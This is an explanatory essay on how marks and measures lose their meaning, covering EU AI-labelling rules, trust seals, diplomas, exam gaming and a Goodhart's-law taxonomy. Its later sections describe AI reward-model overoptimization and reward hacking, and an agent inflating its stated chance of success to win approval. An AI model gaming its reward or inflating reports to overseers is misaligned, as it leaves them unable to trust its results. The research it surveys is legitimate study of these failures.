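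Another possibility is to label the risk of being misled instead of the use of AI. *Unspectacular Feed* describes research that compared labels describing how a post was made with labels warning that it might mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels that gave only the AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post, and warnings about harm, with or without the origin, were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation. Such a warning is closer to a mark of quality. Like a hallmark, it takes more work than a mark of origin because somebody has to examine each post, whereas a company can add a mark of origin automatically.

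A label's wording can blur this difference. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews research in which people correctly connected the label "AI Generated" with AI-made content but took "Deepfake" or "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them.

### The marking duties in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides responsibilities between providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them, for example to make a video or write for a news site. Providers must mark AI-made or AI-altered audio, images, video and text so that machines can identify them as such. Their marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible.

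Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. They must also disclose AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Unlike a provider's mark, which can be invisible to the public, these disclosures must reach people directly.

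The article took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December to start marking, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). On 2 December, the Polish technology magazine iMagazine reported in *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) that the new duties applied from that day. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

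A voluntary code sets out how to comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published the final version in June 2026. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that the code generally asks providers to combine signed metadata with invisible watermarks, because no single technique is enough. By 18 November, the code had 266 signatories (European Commission, 2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and 219 the section for deployers.

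The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* says that signatories can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance. Companies that choose other methods must show that these are adequate, and national authorities will assess them case by case. Providers therefore have a good reason to sign the code and adopt its measures, whatever effect the marks have on the public.

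### Compliance when readers are still misled

The Commission presents Article 50 as a response to the risks of deception and manipulation, but a provider can meet its duty without removing those risks. Suppose a news site uses Claude to write an article about a vaccine, and the article contains a false claim. An editor reviews it properly but misses the error, and the site publishes it under its own responsibility. Anthropic has met its duty because the text carries a watermark. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* explains that the site's duty to disclose AI use disappears after genuine, documented human review. The site therefore publishes the article without a disclosure, and readers believe the false claim.

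Most people could not check a text for a watermark even if they suspected one. In early December 2026, Anthropic offered its text detector only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers, news media and researchers, and to some businesses. OpenAI had limited its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. Images and other files are easier to check because both companies have public tools for them, but most people won't upload every picture they see. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points out that providers will have to work with platforms to make the marks visible.

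Defenders of the rules can reply that this asks too much of a mark of origin. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *European Commission published the final Code of Practice on marking and labelling* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that Europeans have "a right to know" whether AI has made or altered what they see, hear or read. A person can want to know this even when the content is accurate, just as a collector may want to know who made a perfectly good spoon. On this view, the vaccine article is a failure of editing, and its editor is rightly responsible. The Commission also says the transparency duties complement other rules, so it does not expect marks to stop deception by themselves.

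There is also a case for not giving everyone a text detector yet. OpenAI cited "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" when it kept its own detector off the public web. A teacher with such a tool might accuse an honest student after a false alarm, or take a clean result as proof that another student wrote every word. Fact-checkers and regulators are more likely to know the tool's limits, and readers can benefit from what they find. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

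These are good answers to the charge that marks can't identify lies, but weaker ones on the right to know. A reader who can neither see a text watermark nor test for one learns nothing from it unless someone else passes the result on. However, IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, reads the code as committing signatories to a detection system that the public can use. Anthropic describes its restricted access as consistent with the code and plans to widen access.

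None of this shows that regulators have already replaced the goal with the mark. An invisible mark may be a sensible first step, because platforms can't display a text's origin if the text carries no sign of it. Regulators would begin to replace the goal if they learned that labels left people no better informed but still considered the policy a success because most AI output was marked. They could test whether labels inform people by repeating the image experiment with the labels people now see in their feeds, including on posts that pair false claims with ordinary photographs.

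## How much a mark tells you

A mark is evidence about its holder. How strong that evidence is depends on how often good firms carry the mark and how often bad firms do. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(mark | good) / P(mark | bad)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(mark | good) is the probability that a firm carries the mark given that it is good. If the ratio is 9, good firms are nine times as likely as bad ones to have the mark. If it is 1, both are equally likely to have it, and the mark is no evidence. If it is below 1, the mark is a reason to trust a firm less.

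Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines this ratio with what the relying party already believed. It is simplest in odds, which here means the number of good firms for every bad one:

odds that a marked firm is good = odds before seeing the mark × likelihood ratio

Suppose a trade has 1,000 firms and half of them are good, so the odds that any one firm is good are 1 to 1. If 90% of good firms and 10% of bad firms pass the test and get the mark, the likelihood ratio is 9, and the odds that a marked firm is good are 9 to 1. 450 of the good firms and 50 of the bad ones have the mark, so a marked firm has a 90% chance of being good.

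Then the bad firms find out what the inspectors check, and 60% of them learn to pass. Now 450 good firms and 300 bad ones carry the mark, so the probability that a marked firm is good falls to 60%. Nothing has changed for the good firms, and the certificate looks the same, so a buyer could easily go on assuming 90%.

So far every firm has taken the test. Suppose instead that the mark is voluntary, that 40% of good firms and 80% of bad firms apply, and that 90% of applicants of each kind pass. The mark then goes to 180 good firms and 360 bad ones. Only 33% of marked firms are good, compared with about 70% of unmarked firms. Economists call this adverse selection, as in Akerlof's used-car market, where the cars that owners offer for sale are worse than the ones they keep.

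| | Good firms with the mark | Bad firms with the mark | Likelihood ratio | Chance a marked firm is good | Chance an unmarked firm is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict test, everyone takes it | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| Bad firms learn to pass | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| Mostly bad firms apply | 36% | 72% | 0.5 | 33% | 70% |

In the second row, having the mark raises a firm's chance of being good only from 50% to 60%, but lacking it lowers the chance to 20%. When most firms hold a mark, having it can be weak evidence that a firm is good while lacking it can still be strong evidence that a firm is not.

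The share of good firms in the trade also matters. If only one firm in ten is good, passing the strict test in the first row raises the odds that a firm is good from 1:9 to 1:1, so half the marked firms are bad even though the test is as accurate as before.

### Why the mark must cost the bad more

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out how a mark can separate good from bad even when nobody can observe quality directly. The mark has to cost the bad more than it costs the good, and the reward has to lie between the two costs:

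cost to the good < reward < cost to the bad

Degrees are the standard example. Suppose employers can't tell quick workers from slow ones, and pay graduates $100,000 more over a career. Counting fees, lost wages and effort, a degree costs a quick student $70,000. A slow student needs extra years and a tutor, so the same degree costs $130,000. Only quick students enrol, so employers are right to pay graduates more, even if the course taught nothing useful for work.

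This separation disappears if the reward grows too large. If graduates' extra pay rises to $150,000, the degree is worth getting for slow students too. The same happens if an easier course lowers their cost to $90,000.

A flat fee can separate honest firms from dishonest ones when combined with a strict test, but not by itself, since both pay the same amount. Suppose a mark costs $8,000 to apply for and is worth $20,000 to any firm that gets it. An honest firm with a 90% chance of passing gains $10,000 on average by applying. A dishonest firm with a 10% chance loses $6,000 on average, so it stays away. But if a weaker test raises the dishonest firm's chance to 60%, it gains $4,000 on average and will apply. Weakening the test therefore leads more dishonest firms to apply and lets a larger share of them pass.

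Good firms may also have less to gain from a certificate. A shop that customers already trust doesn't need one as much as a shop they have reason to avoid. This is one way a trade could end up in the third row of the table.

### Privacy seals on websites

Something like this seems to have happened with online privacy seals. In the late 1990s certifiers began offering websites a badge to display on their sign-up and checkout pages. The best-known certifier was TRUSTe. A rival, BBBOnLine, belonged to the Better Business Bureau network. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed such schemes as an alternative to regulation.

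*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without these seals among about half a million of the web's most popular sites. To judge which deserved trust, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites. It gave each sign-up form a different email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on a virtual computer to scan for spyware, and checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

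| | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy | Share not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Most sites with a TRUSTe seal were trustworthy, but they were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites carried the seal, compared with about 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.45. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal.

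TRUSTe sites still did worse when Edelman compared only sites that had sign-up forms or offered software. He made this comparison because sites with seals may tend to be more complicated, which would give them more ways to fail an automated test. The TRUSTe sites also did worse when he allowed for a site's traffic and for whether its address ended in .com or .org.

TRUSTe replied that some of the worst sites Edelman had named were no longer in its programme, which weakens his examples more than his totals. It also said that SiteAdvisor was a useful monitoring tool but no authority on privacy, and that it sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. Such errors could explain the gap between sites with and without the seal only if they were more common for the kind of site that joined TRUSTe, and the comparison of complex sites makes that less likely.

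The complaint about privacy is fairer, because SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe checked different things. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how much email a site could send or forbid it to bundle spyware with its downloads, so a site could send its users hundreds of messages a week and keep its seal. But Edelman argued that users took the seal as a general sign of good business practice, and if they did, the messages count against the seal.

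BBBOnLine's rules did not cover junk mail or spyware either, yet its sites did better. The most likely reason is how it chose them. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen privacy rules. People in the industry credited the scheme's success to its detailed evaluations. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' self-assessments, and in its first ten years it revoked only two seals. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and did not require any member to change anything in response.

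The top annual fees were similar, at $7,999 for TRUSTe and $7,000 for BBBOnLine, so price can't explain the difference. The deterrent to dishonest sites was BBBOnLine's scrutiny. Both certifiers collected fees from the sites they approved, which gave them a short-run reason to be lenient.

BBBOnLine's advantage is less certain than TRUSTe's disadvantage. If its 287 sites had been no better than the rest, about seven would have been untrustworthy. The actual count was three, which could be luck, and Edelman found no statistically significant effect for the seal. BBBOnLine's method was also slow. The scheme had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later stopped accepting new ones.

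If TRUSTe's seal was a bad sign, it is odd that firms kept paying for it. Edelman suggested that many users learn slowly and go on trusting a seal because its early holders deserved their trust. TRUSTe's old membership lists fit this explanation. None of its 28 sites in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 2.2% of 319 a year later and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. But he had no tests from those years, so he had to assume that a site's later behaviour indicated its earlier behaviour.

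### What a diploma adds to pay

People with diplomas earn more than people without them, but that alone does not show that employers pay for the certificate, because people who finish school have usually learned more and may be more persistent. To measure the value of the certificate, a researcher has to compare people who differ only in whether they have one.

*The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (Clark and Martorell, 2014) compares students in Florida and Texas who narrowly passed or narrowly failed the exit exam required for a diploma. A student who passes by one point knows about as much as one who fails by one point, but an employer who judged by diplomas would treat the one who passed like a typical diploma holder and the one who failed like a typical person without a diploma. A jump in earnings at the passing score would therefore show what the diploma itself was worth.

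According to Yettick (2014), the study followed 89,197 students who had reached the end of twelfth grade without yet passing, for up to 11 years. Those who then barely passed later earned virtually the same as those who barely failed. The estimates leave room for a modest effect. In an earlier working paper, Martorell and Clark (2010) could rule out a gain above 8% in either state, and above 5% or 6% with the two states combined. Even a gain that large would be smaller than the raw difference in pay between people with and without diplomas, and smaller than earlier studies had estimated.

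Clark (2010), in *School qualifications*, concluded that the American diploma "sends only a weak productivity signal". The pay data fit that conclusion, but they would look much the same if the diploma were good evidence of productivity and employers didn't need it. Students who failed the exam badly later earned less than those who just missed, so the scores tracked something that employers valued. An employer who has read the references, seen the work history and held an interview may already know most of what the scores reflect. For that employer, the relevant likelihood ratio is the one among applicants who look equally good on everything else, and it may be close to 1.

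Employers may also not know who has a diploma. Yettick repeats an example from the study in which Nationwide Insurance asked schools in the 1980s for the records of 1,200 applicants who had given permission, and got 93 responses. When checking is that hard, an applicant can just claim to have a diploma, and that claim is weaker evidence than a diploma.

The result also comes from students near the bottom of their year. Stronger students need the diploma to go on to a degree, so losing it could hurt them far more than it hurt the students in this study.

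### When stakes muddle the evidence

Spence's condition works well when candidates differ only in quality, so that the better ones find the test easier. But candidates may also differ in how well they can game it. Some can afford a coach, some are good at guessing what examiners want, and some are more willing to cheat. The relying party sees only the score, so it can't tell whether a high score came from quality or from gaming.

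Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, analysed what happens to such a score as the stakes rise. They call the score someone would get with nothing to gain from it the "natural action", and a person's capacity to push it higher "gaming ability". In a simple version of the model, which they use in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), the score x is:

x = η + sγ

Here η (eta) is the natural score, γ (gamma) is gaming ability, and s is larger when the reward depends more on the score or when the score is easier to manipulate.

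Suppose one candidate has a natural score of 70 and a gaming ability of 5, and another has 55 and 30. With nothing at stake (s = 0), they score 70 and 55. When s is 0.5, they score 72.5 and 70, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 2.5. When s is 1, they score 75 and 85, so the weaker candidate scores higher.

The same thing happens across a whole population. If natural scores and gaming ability are unrelated, the share of the variation in scores that comes from natural differences is:

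Var(η) / (Var(η) + s²Var(γ))

If the two traits vary equally, this share is 100% when s is 0, 80% when s is 0.5, 50% when s is 1 and 20% when s is 2. Frankel and Kartik proved under more general assumptions that higher stakes make the score more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action.

Gaming makes scores weaker evidence because some candidates are better at it than others. If everyone were equally good at it, each score would rise by the same amount, and the relying party could subtract it. A pass mark can make this worse, since a candidate just below it has a lot to gain from a few extra points.

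Another of their results concerns who else is looking. When more people start to use a score, it can become less informative for those who already used it. A lender might find that credit scores predict repayment well. If landlords and employers then start to ask for them too, borrowers have more reason to open and close accounts just to improve their scores, and the lender's predictions get worse. A certifier usually wants as many relying parties as possible, so a mark's success can be part of what weakens it. (One remedy is for the people who use a score to commit to giving it less weight.)

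### A Brazilian exam that became more informative

*Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) tests the idea on the ENEM, a national exam in Brazil. The government created the exam in 1998 to provide information about high schools, so it mattered little to the students who sat it. In 2009 the education ministry redesigned it for university admissions. Brazil's federal universities, which are free and highly selective, then replaced their own entrance exams with it, some at once and others five or more years later.

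Most Brazilian students go to university near home, so in the same year the same exam could matter a great deal in a state whose universities had adopted it and hardly at all in a state whose universities had not. The researchers compared how results changed in the two groups of states, using students who would probably have taken the exam either way.

Higher stakes widened the gap in average scores between private-school and public-school students by about 10%. Private schools in Brazil often teach to entrance exams, and the gap widened especially for those with a curriculum built around test preparation. On this evidence alone, higher stakes seem to have made scores less informative, because richer students could pay for better preparation.

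But the scores also became better at predicting who would stay at university and graduate. The correlations rose by roughly 10% to 30%, depending on the outcome. They rose even among students on the same course, so higher scores getting people into better courses does not fully explain the increase. Reyes and colleagues could not tell whether the scores also became better at predicting earnings, because their wage data came from too early in the students' careers.

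This does not contradict the theorem, which is about how much a score reveals about the natural action. A university choosing students may care more about whether they will work hard and learn new material, and preparing for a difficult exam takes both. Reyes and colleagues went through the results question by question and found that private-school students had improved across a wide range of skills in the school and university curriculum, with larger improvements tending to come in the skills that best predicted success at university. Much of the preparation was therefore not gaming, in the sense of raising a score without serving the goal. Access to it was still unequal, because poorer students often could not afford the same schools and courses.

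Higher stakes can make a mark better or worse evidence, depending on what people do to get it. Preparing for the ENEM may teach a student some mathematics, but website operators don't become more honest by ticking boxes on a form about their own honesty.

### What to ask about a mark

Someone relying on a mark seldom knows what share of good firms and what share of bad firms hold it, but can often find out something about who applies, who fails and how much it costs to pass.

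How much a mark tells you depends first on whether firms choose to apply for it. British silversmiths have to submit most of their wares for hallmarking, so dishonest ones can't be over-represented just because they are keener to apply. When a mark is voluntary, it helps to know why some firms haven't applied. If the best-known firms in a trade don't bother, not having the mark means little, and a firm that has it may have needed help to look respectable.

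Pass rates are useful but easy to misread, because a high one can mean either that the test barely separates good firms from bad or that bad firms expect to fail and don't apply. Suppose half of all applicants are bad and 98% of applicants pass. Even if every good applicant passes, 96% of the bad ones must pass too, so good applicants are at most about 1.04 times as likely to pass as bad ones (a likelihood ratio of 1.04). Now suppose that 90% of good firms and 5% of bad ones apply, and all of them pass. A good firm is then 18 times as likely as a bad one to hold the mark, even though no applicant failed. To tell these cases apart, someone relying on the mark could check whether the certifier has refused or expelled any firms, or what happened when someone submitted a product with a known fault.

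How much a mark tells you depends more on how hard it is for a bad firm to get than on the price of the certificate. If a restaurant with a dirty kitchen knows about an inspection a week ahead, it can pass by cleaning up once. If the inspector may come on any day of the year, the easiest way to pass may be to keep the kitchen clean.

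## Four ways a measure and its goal come apart

A measure can stop tracking its goal even when nobody cheats, and a fix for one cause may do nothing for another. Manheim and Garrabrant sorted the causes into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The scheme began as Garrabrant's blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates all four with basketball, where height is a proxy for skill because tall people tend to play better.

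### Regressional: the winners were partly lucky

A random seven-foot stranger would probably be worse at basketball than the best player, who in Garrabrant's example is only six foot three. Height and skill don't match exactly, so a coach who picks by height alone gets some skill and some height that came without it. In the simplest model, the measure is the goal plus random noise:

M = G + noise

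Suppose judges taste thousands of wines once each and give a gold medal to the top 1%. G is a wine's quality, and M is its score, which equals quality plus noise from things like the judge's mood and the order of tasting. If quality and noise each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit, the medal winners average 3.8 units above the mean on M but only 1.9 on G. Winners chosen directly by quality would average 2.7 on G.

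Half of the winners' apparent lead is luck, because half of the variation in scores is noise. In general, the expected quality of a wine with a given score is:

expected G = mean of G + (M − mean of M) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

Tougher rules against cheating can't close this gap, since nobody cheated. Limiting the medal to the top 0.1% doesn't close it either. Those wines average 4.8 on M and 2.4 on G, so the winners are better, but their scores overstate their quality by more. Reducing noise does help. If the judges taste every wine twice and average the two scores, the average quality of the top 1% rises from 1.9 to 2.2.

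Garrabrant considers this the mildest of the four kinds and the hardest to avoid. A buyer who can see only the scores should still choose the highest-scoring wine, but should expect it to be less remarkable than its score suggests.

### Extremal: the top scorers are unusual in other ways

Height correlates with basketball skill among people of ordinary height, but the correlation does not hold far outside that range. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8 feet 11 inches tall and needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation, which estimates values inside the range of past observations, and extrapolation, which estimates values outside it.

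An assay office that gave prizes for the purest silver would have the same problem. Up to the sterling standard, more silver in a spoon means the buyer is cheated less. But pure silver would win the prize, and it is too soft for good cutlery. The hallmark avoids this because it sets a minimum purity and gives no extra credit above it.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The certifier may have inferred too simple a relationship between the measure and the goal from too narrow a range of cases. Or the relationship itself may change at some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In both cases, years of good results with ordinary candidates are weak evidence that the measure will work for the most extreme ones.

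Rare large errors can have a similar effect. Suppose 100,000 firms take a test that is exact for almost all of them, but one firm in 1,000 has a fault in its records that adds ten points to its score, whatever its quality. Across all the firms, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.95. For the wine tasting it was only 0.71. Yet the tasting is much better at finding the very best:

| Who gets the mark | Average quality, noisy wine tasting | Average quality, test with rare large errors |
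|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0 |

When only 100 firms can have the mark, the 100 with faulty records take every place, and their quality is no better than average. A certifier who saw quality rise as the mark was narrowed from the top 10% of firms to the top 1% would have had good reason to narrow it further.

The outcome therefore depends on the "tail" of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are so rare that a very high score usually requires high quality too. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, the chance of an error above a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as that size grows, so a very high score is more likely to come from one huge error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*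 for errors unrelated to quality. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average quality of those above the bar falls back to the general average as the bar rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, that average rises without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turned the heavy-tailed case into a rough warning about how selective to be. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share than:

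√(1/ρ² − 1)

When a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with its goal, the smallest share of candidates that can be selected safely is nearly half. At 0.99 it is 14%, and selecting only the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume thick-tailed errors. If the errors are normally distributed, a much smaller share can be selected safely.

Both papers' main results assume that the error is independent of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers still shrinks towards zero, but the goal keeps rising. They call this outcome "benign". They also built a case in which large errors go with low quality, and selecting on the measure drives the goal to its minimum. In that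 case the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a certifier needs to know both how heavy the tail is and whether the worst candidates have the largest errors in their favour.

### AI reward models that were pushed too far

AI developers met this problem when they began to train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a "reward model" learns from their choices to predict which answers people will like. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly on the reward model.

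Asking people to judge every answer would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead and called its score the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models to predict which answers the large one scored higher, and used these as proxies. In one set of experiments, a language model wrote n answers to a question, and the researchers kept the one with the highest proxy score. As n grew, the gold score of the chosen answers rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Reinforcement learning, which trains the language model by trial and error, had a similar result.

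For the best-of-n experiments, this formula fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard statistical distance. α and β depend on the proxy, and the starting score is zero. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, so going twice as far as the best point erases the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

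"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" applies the four-part taxonomy to its own results. If the proxy had been the gold score plus well-behaved noise, the gold score would always have risen with the proxy, only more slowly. The paper attributes the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal failure. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

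That was with models from the GPT-3 generation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the pattern consistent across later training methods and model sizes. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports an experiment in which strong selection did harm only when the checker was a bad proxy. With a learned checker, the true score of the chosen answer peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048. With an exact checker that ran the answers to test them, the score rose steadily to 0.83.

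More data makes a learned proxy safer, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons used to build the proxy, and K is how far the developer lets the answers move, measured this time as the KL divergence itself. Once K passes roughly log M, moving the answers further adds no gain and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

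Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for a general-purpose AI system, because nobody has a full mathematical description of the gap between what developers want and what the system learns. The experiments don't refute this. Researchers could draw the curve because they had a gold score to check against, and a developer whose real goal is human approval, or something harder to define, has no complete substitute for one. The evidence on tails is only partly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two reward models looked mostly light-tailed, but they thought the errors were probably related to quality, in which case the favourable theorem would not apply.

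### Causal: the sign without the thing

Someone who wants to be taller might take up basketball after noticing that basketball players are tall. Height and playing basketball are correlated, but playing doesn't make anyone taller.

A certifier can make this mistake too. Suppose a trade has 100 careful firms with two accidents a year each and 100 careless firms with ten each. Careful managers like to write things down, so 90 of the careful firms have a safety manual, compared with 10 of the careless ones. Firms with a manual average 2.8 accidents a year, and firms without one average 9.2. The certifier concludes that manuals prevent accidents and requires one for the safety mark. The remaining firms buy a standard manual and put it on a shelf. Every firm now has a manual, but the average across all firms is still six accidents a year.

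No firm has lied, and a survey of ten thousand firms would have shown the same misleading correlation. To find out whether manuals prevent accidents, the certifier would have to give manuals to some firms at random and compare their accident rates with those of the other firms.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes between choosing and intervening. Before the rule, a customer who picked a firm because it had a manual was choosing well, since the manual was a sign of a careful manager. Once the rule made every firm have a manual, having one no longer indicated a careful manager. A feature that helps buyers choose a firm can therefore be a bad one for a certifier to require.

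### When effort moves to the measured task

A requirement can also do harm when what it measures is worth having. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If the employer rewards the measured tasks, workers spend less time on the others.

Suppose a care home has ten hours of staff time a day to divide between preventing bedsores, which its public rating covers, and keeping residents company, which the rating ignores. Each extra hour on a task helps less than the one before, so let the value to residents be:

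√h₁ + √h₂

where h₁ and h₂ are the hours on each task. An even split gives 4.47. If the manager cares only about the rating, all ten hours go to bedsores, and the value drops to 3.16. Residents do have fewer bedsores, so the rating is accurate, but they are worse off overall. Counting bedsores more precisely or raising the reward for a good rating would only strengthen the manager's reason to neglect company.

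Most managers care about more than the rating. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's argument to AI systems, using a model in which the agent gives weight to both the true goal and the evaluation. If the care home's manager gives company half as much weight as bedsores, the manager's best plan is to spend eight hours on bedsores and two on company. This plan is worth 4.24 to residents, so even moderate concern for the unmeasured task prevents most of the loss.

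IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* reviews evidence from real workplaces. In 2002 the US agency that runs Medicare began publishing some of the quality measures it tracked in nursing homes. The published measures improved and the unpublished ones got significantly worse, although the researchers couldn't tell whether residents were worse off on balance. Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, switched to paying fitters per windscreen. Within a year, output per fitter rose by over 40%, but the quality of the work fell, so the company made fitters repair their faulty installations before taking new jobs.

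Wentworth's *Constructing Goodhart* points out that rewarding one task hurts the others only when no slack is left. Its example is a nail factory that managers judge by the number of nails it makes. If the factory's mould produces giant, useless nails, a smaller mould gives more nails and better ones. Once the factory has made all the easy improvements, it can raise the count only by making nails too small or too weak. Wentworth expects most real organisations to be near that point already, because people usually agree quickly to changes with no downside.

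In the care home example, suppose staff waste four of their ten hours and split the other six evenly between bedsores and company, which gives a value of 3.46. When a bedsore rating is introduced, staff first put the wasted hours into bedsores. With seven hours on bedsores and three on company, the value rises to 4.38. To improve the rating further, staff must take time from company, and once all three hours are gone, the value has fallen to 3.16. Evaluators who stopped early would correctly conclude that the rating had been a success up to that point.

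Wang and Huang prove that an agent will under-invest in whatever the evaluation misses, compared with the best possible use of a fixed budget. The result can fall short of that and still be better than it was before anyone measured anything.

An experiment at Chinese electronics manufacturers, also in the IZA review, doesn't fully fit the slack argument. Bonuses for output raised both production and defects, but defects rose only among workers whose basic pay was an hourly wage. The researchers suggested that workers on piece rates were already near their limit, while those on hourly pay had more room to speed up. On Wentworth's account, these hourly workers should have been able to produce more without lowering quality. Perhaps they had been using the spare time to work carefully. In any case, an inspector who sees people working below full speed can't assume that they could speed up without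 lowering quality.

### Adversarial: Volkswagen's test mode

In an adversarial failure, someone with a different goal learns which measure counts and acts on that knowledge. For example, people who hope to play professional basketball might lie about their height. According to Garrabrant, adversarial failure is the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original remark about monetary policy.

The best-known case involving a certificate is Volkswagen's. A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a model in the United States. In the standard emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the test from signals such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and turned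 them down on the road. In September 2015, the EPA announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The cars were clean on the rollers, and the laboratory measured them correctly. Averaging ten tests of each car, which would help with the wine judges, would have produced the same misleading result. A lower legal limit wouldn't have exposed the software either. The researchers found the problem by testing the cars in conditions that the software didn't treat as a test.

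Exaggeration is easier to deal with when the penalty for it is known. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, consider an agent that must report how likely its plan is to succeed before someone approves it. The agent loses points for inaccurate reports but gains points from approval. Suppose the approver wants plans with at least a 60% chance of success, approval is worth 0.04 points, and the penalty for exaggerating is the square of the amount added. An agent that believes the chance is 60% can report 80% without losing points overall, since 0.2 squared is 0.04. An agent that believes it is 50% would lose 0.09 points by reporting 80%, which is more than approval is worth, so it doesn't. If the approver sets the bar at 80%, it approves the right plans even though some reports are inflated.

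This works because exaggeration costs more the further it goes from the truth, and the approver can calculate how much more. It would not have worked on Volkswagen, because once the company had written its software, disguising a dirtier car cost hardly any more. A single higher bar also fails when candidates differ in their ability to game a test, as in the situation Frankel and Kartik analysed in *Muddled Information*.

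### How a coding benchmark wore out

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. An AI system receives the code and a description of a problem, such as a bug, and writes a change to fix it. Hidden tests then check whether the change works. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after software developers had screened problems from an earlier benchmark, so "Verified" was a kind of certification mark. For a time, a model's score on it was one of the main measures of how well the model could program.

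In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

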